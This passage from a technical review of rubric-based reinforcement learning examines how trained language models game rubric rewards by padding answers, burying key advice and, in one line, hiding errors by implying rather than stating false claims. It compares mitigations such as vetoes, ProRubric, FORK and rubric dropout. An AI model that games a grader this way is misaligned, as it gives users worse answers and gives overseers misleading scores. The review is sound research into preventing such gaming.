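With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, learning slowed considerably but didn't stop. The policy still achieved about a third of the usual gain in coverage, with about a sixth of the usual loss in appropriateness. This doesn't fully support the paper's argument that a KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. Weaker KL penalties were worse than no penalty, since they reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness.

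### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained a Qwen3-4B policy for each of three other domains. To compare them, they scored answers to 200 prompts per domain on four general criteria: the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and repetition, and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change after training, the reward for two of the edits, and how often two rubric-free judges preferred the *untrained* model in pairs with a clear winner.

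| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6 Luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Points are easiest to earn in medicine, where naming an item often earns credit even without analysis. Science criteria require more than a mention. For example, one requires the answer to derive a threshold energy from a conserved quantity. Of 300 edits that named an item, 195 left the science reward unchanged. Science answers could still earn more by adding real material, and they became repetitive as a result.

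Whether the science policy got worse depends on how one weighs completeness against unhelpful or repeated material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained policy's answers overall, even though no more than 1% of those it preferred passed the criterion on unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The trained answers were much more complete, with coverage on ResearchQA rising from 51.8 to 62.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have judged the added coverage worth the extra reading, while GPT-5.6 Luna didn't.

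In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy despite its lower appropriateness. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also trained Qwen3-4B on chat rubrics and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares whole answers. Its score rose from 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 late in training. Training past the peak did some harm, but the policy was still better than at the start.

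Writing is the exception, because its answers improved on every measure shown even though its reward for added substance is the second highest in the table. The paper does not explain why. A story or an essay may have room for more material, whereas a worried parent needs the important advice first. If so, this reward predicts how answers will change but not whether the change is harmful.

These domains differ in both their rubrics and their tasks, so we can't isolate the effect of either. Science has 7.5 criteria per question, including some with negative weights, while the others have 27 to 32 positive ones. Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model of the same size on instruction-following prompts with 4 to 9 criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became 33% shorter. With so few criteria, there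 may have been little to gain from adding material. But the run lasted only 50 steps, and the researchers tested the model on the same 81 prompts they used to choose its best version.

### Missing criteria or compensation?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, which let a response add padding and lose almost no points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to *compensation*, in which a response misses the decision that matters but makes up the points on easier criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) raises the same objection to weighted sums.

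The two explanations lead to different predictions. If missing criteria are the whole problem, only the qualities the rubric omits should suffer, and adding criteria for them should solve it, even with a weighted sum. If compensation is the problem, the policy should also sacrifice listed criteria when that makes other points easier to earn, and combining the same criteria differently should help.

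Trained models can get worse on some of the criteria a rubric lists. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, satisfaction of criteria that prohibit unwanted content fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. In Xia and colleagues' chat run, scores on conciseness criteria declined steadily while the total score kept rising. The policy listed irrelevant or redundant content to meet other criteria. Missing criteria can't fully explain these declines, since the rubrics already covered the qualities that got worse.

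But Xia and colleagues also found gaps in the rubrics. They sorted the chat criteria into five broad areas, such as factual reliability and communication style, and the rubric for a single prompt covered only two to five of the areas in its domain. Their training judge was GPT-4.1 mini, so judge errors may also have contributed. An uneven distribution of weight between areas doesn't predict where answers worsen most. They found the most even distribution in medicine, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the largest fall in appropriateness.

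Direct changes to the reward support both explanations about equally. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, regrouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and adding one criterion about answering the request and staying in scope recovered nearly as much. The second result may be inflated, because the new criterion rewards almost the same thing that the appropriateness score measures.

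The formula for $\Delta$ shows how the two causes can work together. A missing criterion removes the penalty term, and summation lets a passage earn credit even if it buries the most important advice. Even with a complete list, padding would still raise the expected score wherever the likely credits outweigh the likely penalties. Changing how the criteria are combined would not penalize errors that no criterion covers.

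## Do penalties stop the gaming?

Making deductions larger or adding more of them barely reduced padding in most experiments that tried it. Rewards that cancel credit instead of subtracting from it did somewhat better, but most of their benefit seems to come from no longer scoring each criterion separately. The biggest improvements came from rewards that check every sentence of an answer or compare whole answers, but these also have weaknesses.

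### Adding deductions to the sum

In the simplest test of penalties, Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with pitfall criteria and another without them, and both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing useful pitfalls without human intuition. Their rubrics contained few pitfalls, and many of those repeated required points, so the result is better evidence about those pitfalls than about penalties in general.

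Ryu and colleagues tried heavier penalties in the medical setup where ordinary coverage training had produced answers of over 9,000 characters. While grading an answer, the judge also identified the absence-based criteria and raised their weights. Under its prompt, the penalty for violating one should be at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more of the other criteria. The new weight could be several times the highest weight in the original rubric.

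A second variant kept the weights unchanged and added the same two criteria to every rubric. One requires every part of the answer to be needed, and the other requires every claim to be correct and supported. The table compares both variants with ordinary training and with OnlineRubrics, the method that adds criteria during training. For the win rates, a judge that didn't see the rubric compared each trained model with the untrained model.

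| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters per answer | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Heavier absence-based weights | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Two universal criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |

The heavier weights shortened answers by 1%. The win rate rose on one test set and fell slightly on the other. A larger weight can't help with an error that no criterion covers, and these rubrics covered few errors.

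The procedure may also have added noise, because the judge chose the weights separately for each answer, based partly on what that answer did. Suppose two answers each earn 40 of 92 presence-based points and avoid the only listed error. If the judge makes avoiding the error worth 10 points for the first answer and 50 for the second, the first scores 0.49 (50/102) and the second 0.63 (90/142). Training would then favour the second answer even though the two are equally good. Using the same weights for the whole group would prevent this.

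The universal criteria have a different problem, since a single bad sentence makes an answer fail them. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being correct, a ten-sentence answer passes 60% of the time and a forty-sentence answer 13% of the time. Once a policy writes long answers, nearly all of them fail, so the criteria rarely distinguish between them, and adding another false sentence to an answer that already fails doesn't lower its reward. The policy trained with these criteria satisfied 34.0% of the rubrics' own absence-based criteria, compared with 37.2% after ordinary training and 40.4% before any training.

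A similar criterion, about answering the request and staying in scope, did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It was between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight. Adding it to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 without lowering coverage. Answers were still long, averaging 10,600 characters, down from 11,700.

The same paper also tried changing the existing weights. It tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness was 25.3, versus 26.0 with the original weights, and answers became slightly longer. However, only 2.6% of the criteria became penalties, so this was a weak test of deductions.

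Those runs already included a penalty for length. An answer longer than 4,096 tokens lost reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. But 11,700 characters is only about 3,000 tokens, so most of the padded answers were probably below the threshold, where the penalty does nothing to discourage padding.

Some developers write a fixed list of penalties for known tricks. RIFL, the training method introduced with the AdvancedIF benchmark in November 2025, adds negative criteria for known failure modes, according to Yang and colleagues in *Rubric Dropout*. They point out that somebody has to write these criteria. A narrow penalty can work when the fault is easy to recognize. For example, irrelevant Python code became less common after Shao and colleagues' system added a criterion against it. General padding is harder to describe in a criterion because the same paragraph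 can be useful in one answer and unnecessary in another.

### Penalties that credit can't offset

In a sum, an answer can make up for any deduction by earning enough points elsewhere. A *veto* prevents this by cancelling the credit. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about seven criteria per question, including pitfalls for likely hallucinations and reasoning mistakes. Half the reward depends on the final answer and half on the weighted share of positive criteria met:

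$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

If the judge confirms that the response has fallen into a pitfall, both parts become zero. A response with the right final answer and 70% of the rubric credit would normally receive 0.85. With a confirmed pitfall it receives nothing, so it ranks below a wrong answer that earned 20% of the rubric credit and scores 0.10. The size of the pitfall's weight, −1 or −2, makes no difference. (Training also included a small separate check on format.)

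The policy trained only on final answers averaged 66.25 across four general and academic benchmark scores. Adding the rubric as a single score for the whole response raised the average to 67.74, and applying each criterion's credit to the relevant part of the response raised it to 68.04. The veto's effect on gaming remains untested in this setting, because none of these comparisons isolates the veto and the benchmarks measure accuracy, which wouldn't reveal padding.

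*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a less drastic method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, or *dimensions*, that follow the stages of the task. In an urgent medical case, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a dimension's points only if it meets all of its criteria.

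Let $z_k = 1$ if the answer complies with every criterion in dimension $k$, and 0 otherwise. Complying with a negative criterion means avoiding its error. Let $W_k$ be the sum of the dimension's weights, ignoring minus signs. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\, z_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The paracetamol rubric shows the effect if its criteria are split into two dimensions. The dosing dimension, worth 14 points, contains the four-hour wait (+5), the daily limit (+3) and the false claim about overdose (−6). The second dimension, worth 4 points, contains the warning sign (+2) and irrelevant material (−2).

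- The concise answer earns the dosing points but names no warning sign, so it scores 14/18, or 0.78.
- The padded answer fails the first dimension because of its false claim and the second because of its history lesson, so it scores 0.
- The blank answer also scores 0, because each dimension requires some content.

If both penalties were reworded as credits and added up without grouping, the padded answer would score 0.56 and the blank one 0.44. Grouping stops a blank answer from earning points, but it also removes partial credit, so an answer that gives the four-hour wait but omits the daily limit earns nothing for dosing.

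Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. If the criteria in a dimension are independent, the average gain from meeting one is proportional to the chance of meeting all the others. In a dimension with four criteria, when the policy meets each of the other three 30% of the time, learning the fourth adds at most 2.7% of the dimension's points on average. At 90% each, it adds up to 73%. Learning an isolated, easy criterion therefore adds little until the policy reliably meets the others in its dimension.

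In practice, the language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Instead of multiplying separate verdicts, the judge decides whether the answer achieves what the paragraph describes. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the answer on that dimension only, regardless of what else the answer contains.

### How much do the failure clauses contribute?

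The table shows the main medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
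| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric plus the fixed criterion on scope | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| ProRubric plus a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The removal was incomplete because it deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording. Edits to the untrained model's answers suggest that the clauses work as intended. Adding a needless, high-risk test to an answer lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points out of 100. The same edit lowered the reward by 1.4 points with the grouped criteria in their original wording and did not lower it with the weighted sum.

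Most of the improvement over the weighted sum doesn't require a veto or even strict grouping. Giving partial credit within each dimension worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and so did having the judge read the ordinary rubric and return a single score from 1 to 10. None of these methods gives an answer a fixed number of points for each criterion. With Qwen3-8B, the single score reached an appropriateness of 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum.

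Rewriting the criteria mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of the lost appropriateness, while grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2. The paper suggests that long lists of technical requirements overburden the judge unless they are condensed.

ProRubric reduces padding by less than a fifth, because it still adds the dimension scores together. The model trained with it wrote answers over three times as long as the untrained model's, and they were still less appropriate. Two judges that didn't see the rubrics disagreed about the overall result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of the medical pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 80.2%.

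In the last row of the table, ProRubric with a modest KL penalty kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and still gained 3.9 points of coverage. The weighted sum reached similar appropriateness only with a penalty four times as strong, and it gained less than half as much coverage. A developer willing to accept slower learning could therefore get a better balance of appropriateness and coverage by combining ProRubric with a KL penalty than by making either one stricter.

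### What a veto costs

A veto makes judge errors more harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a pitfall in 5% of clean answers. Then 56% of groups of 16 clean answers will contain at least one false veto. If eight answers should score 0.9 and eight should score 0.7, their correct advantages are +1 and −1. If a false veto changes one of the 0.7s to zero, that answer gets an advantage of −3.47, while the other answers get +0.66 and −0.26. The update now mostly discourages one acceptable answer, and the advantage gap between the 0.9 and the remaining 0.7 answers shrinks from 2 to 0.92.

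A wrongful failure rate of 5% may be optimistic for a vague criterion. The judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on the fixed criterion about directness and scope. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those failures and found 52.0% unwarranted. If the sample is representative, the judge wrongly failed about 28% of all the answers. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, which suggests that the judge reacted more to length than to missing advice. The criterion still helped as one part of a larger score, but as a veto it would have removed all credit from many reasonable answers.

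Tian and colleagues prevent some false vetoes by ignoring failed judge calls, so a timeout doesn't count as a pitfall. A mistaken pitfall can still cause a false veto, because their judge receives the criterion and the response but not the image. If Gemini misread a chart when it wrote the pitfall, the judge couldn't detect the error, and a correct response could lose all its credit.

Vetoes and strict grouping also produce ties. When ProRubric used a single dimension, for example, roughly two thirds of groups tied. About as many would tie in groups of eight if each answer had a 5% chance of passing.

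The same problem could affect the prompts where partial credit is most valuable. The starting model got none of its eight attempts right on 36% of Tian and colleagues' training questions. The rubric can still reward the better attempts at such a question, but if those attempts all fall into the same pitfall, the veto removes that credit.

A penalty can also teach the policy to hide errors, because it applies only when the judge detects an error. The policy can avoid the penalty either by correcting the error or by implying the false claim instead of stating it.

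### Charging for every sentence

Ryu and colleagues avoid listing errors in advance by adding precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, to the reward. In their method, FORK, a language model first splits the answer into sentences, leaving out greetings and headings. The judge then identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion. If $K_j$ sentences help with criterion $j$, each receives $1/K_j$ of a credit. A sentence's total credit is

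$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

where $m_{ji}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ helps with criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The judge chooses a minimum credit for the answer, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. It also removes later sentences that only repeat earlier ones.

Suppose the judge scores a five-sentence answer to the paracetamol question against the rubric's three positive criteria and sets the minimum credit at 0.5.

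| Sentence | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until four hours after your first dose. | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Take no more than eight of these tablets in 24 hours. | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| So you should leave a gap of four hours. | 0.5 | No, a repeat | Yes |
| Chemists first made paracetamol in the nineteenth century. | 0 | No | Yes |
| Anyone who takes too much feels ill at once. | 0 | No | No |

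Two of the five sentences pass both tests, so precision is 0.4. The answer earns 8 of the 10 available points, so coverage, which the paper calls recall, is 0.8. FORK combines the two as a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the answer scores 0.53, while its first two sentences alone would score 0.89 with the same coverage. Adding one unnecessary sentence to the short version lowers its score to 0.73, and a second lowers it to 0.62. Each further unnecessary sentence lowers the score again, whereas a criterion such as "contains irrelevant material" deducts points only once. This scoring method also doesn't require anyone to predict the false claim about overdoses.

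A harmonic mean also limits how much a high value on one measure can make up for a very low value on the other. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, precision rose by 2.1 percentage points but coverage fell by 6.3.

FORK improved the results far more than heavier penalties did. The table uses the same medical tests as before and includes two alternatives. In the first, the judge decides whether each sentence is necessary, without calculating credits. In the second, holistic preference, the judge compares the answer with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, correctness and necessity together. The answer earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

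| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters per answer | HealthBench coverage | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 | 13.4% | – |
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 25.9% | 7.1% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 25.2% | 74.1% |
| FORK, necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 | 24.5% | 63.4% |
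| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 22.8% | 71.6% |

FORK's answers were less than half as long as those from ordinary training, but they kept about three quarters of the gain in coverage on the first test set and nearly all of it on HealthBench. Setting $\beta$ to 1.25, which gives coverage more weight, raised coverage to 35.8% and still halved the length. In science, FORK with this setting won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for ordinary training. On ResearchQA, it won 67.1%, against 16.1% for ordinary training. But its coverage there was 58.9%, compared with 64.4%, so some of the shorter answers left out material listed in the research rubrics.

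Despite its win rates, the model trained with FORK scored slightly lower for factual correctness than the untrained model. Its medical answers averaged 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 after ordinary training. They were more complete than the untrained model's answers (5.73 against 4.83) and safer (6.06 against 5.46), but less concise (4.49 against 5.58). FORK seems to have let the model add content without the usual loss of accuracy.

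The evaluation also somewhat favours FORK, because the rubric-free judge's prompt penalizes the same faults as FORK's precision measure. With a different prompt, FORK's win rates were higher, at 84.8% on the medical test set and 88.6% on HealthBench. The judges were still language models, and the paper reports no comparison by physicians.

A more serious weakness is that FORK uses the rubric to determine which sentences are necessary. A sentence that contributes to no criterion gets zero credit and never counts as necessary. If the fourth sentence in the example gave a correct warning about drinking alcohol with paracetamol, it would lower the score by the same amount as the history of the drug. An ordinary rubric doesn't reward useful points that its writer missed, but FORK penalizes them. FORK therefore needs a more complete list of required content than an ordinary rubric does, although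 it needs no list of errors.

The judge also has trouble telling which sentences are necessary. On 40 answers, the training judge's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.53 with those of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. The credit calculation helps. When Ryu and colleagues deleted the sentences that the calculation marked as unnecessary, coverage hardly fell until they had removed 40% of the text, whereas deleting the sentences that the judge directly called unnecessary reduced coverage steadily.

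### Judging the whole answer

Holistic preference came close to FORK's win rates with a simpler reward. This is partly because the policy was trained on the same task that the test measured, which was beating the untrained model in a direct comparison. However, its answers covered less of the rubric. Once an answer reliably beats the untrained model's, further improvements earn no extra reward.

The judging criteria seem to matter as much as whether the judge evaluates the answer as a whole. The single 1-to-10 score in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* still led to answers of 10,700 characters. Holistic preference, in which the judge is instructed to check whether every part is needed, kept answers to about 3,600. The models and length limits differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. In the first paper, adding the fixed criterion on scope to the single score raised appropriateness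 from 36.7 to 44.1, which also suggests that the criteria matter.

Another option is to use the rubric to choose training examples instead of rewarding the policy directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned a model on RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model's 54.1 and every version of ProRubric. Its overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Selecting from six finished answers leaves much less room for gaming than making hundreds of updates towards a higher score, but some of the fine-tuned model's advantage may come from the quality of the published answers. The fine-tuned 4B model also scored lower than before on two multiple-choice tests, by 5.7 points in medicine and 5.1 in science.

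### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weighted sum but makes it less predictable. At each training step, Yang and colleagues randomly ignore a fraction $f$ of the criteria for each prompt and calculate the score from the rest. All 16 answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric, so the method adds no judge calls.

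Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion and the other through ten one-point criteria. Ignoring each criterion half the time reduces both leads to 5 points on average. But the first lead is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.6. Answers that are better in many ways are therefore rewarded more consistently than answers that exploit one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation, not as a proven explanation of their results.

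The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for testing. The table gives the peak scores from the stronger judge on HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA, and their averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
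| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In both subjects, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score than any late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't afford a stronger judge to find the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria was too much and lowered the late medical score to 27.7. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most led to an even lower score of 27.0.

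The medical gains are also less certain than the science gains. With a 4B model, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the late medical score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same setting showed no gain, scoring 23.1. These two runs also make the evidence less clear for *Block Dropout*, a variant that drops similar criteria together so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in the later pair of runs, which the paper's main comparison uses, but lost by 1.1 in the earlier pair. It won by 0.8 to 2.2 points in the other five combinations of subject and model size, mostly with one run each.

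These tests score answers against rubrics, so they mainly show whether dropout reduces exploitation of a weak judge. They can't show whether dropout prevents padding that a rubric fails to penalize. Dropout may also weaken existing penalties, because a criterion against a dangerous error has no effect whenever it is randomly dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.
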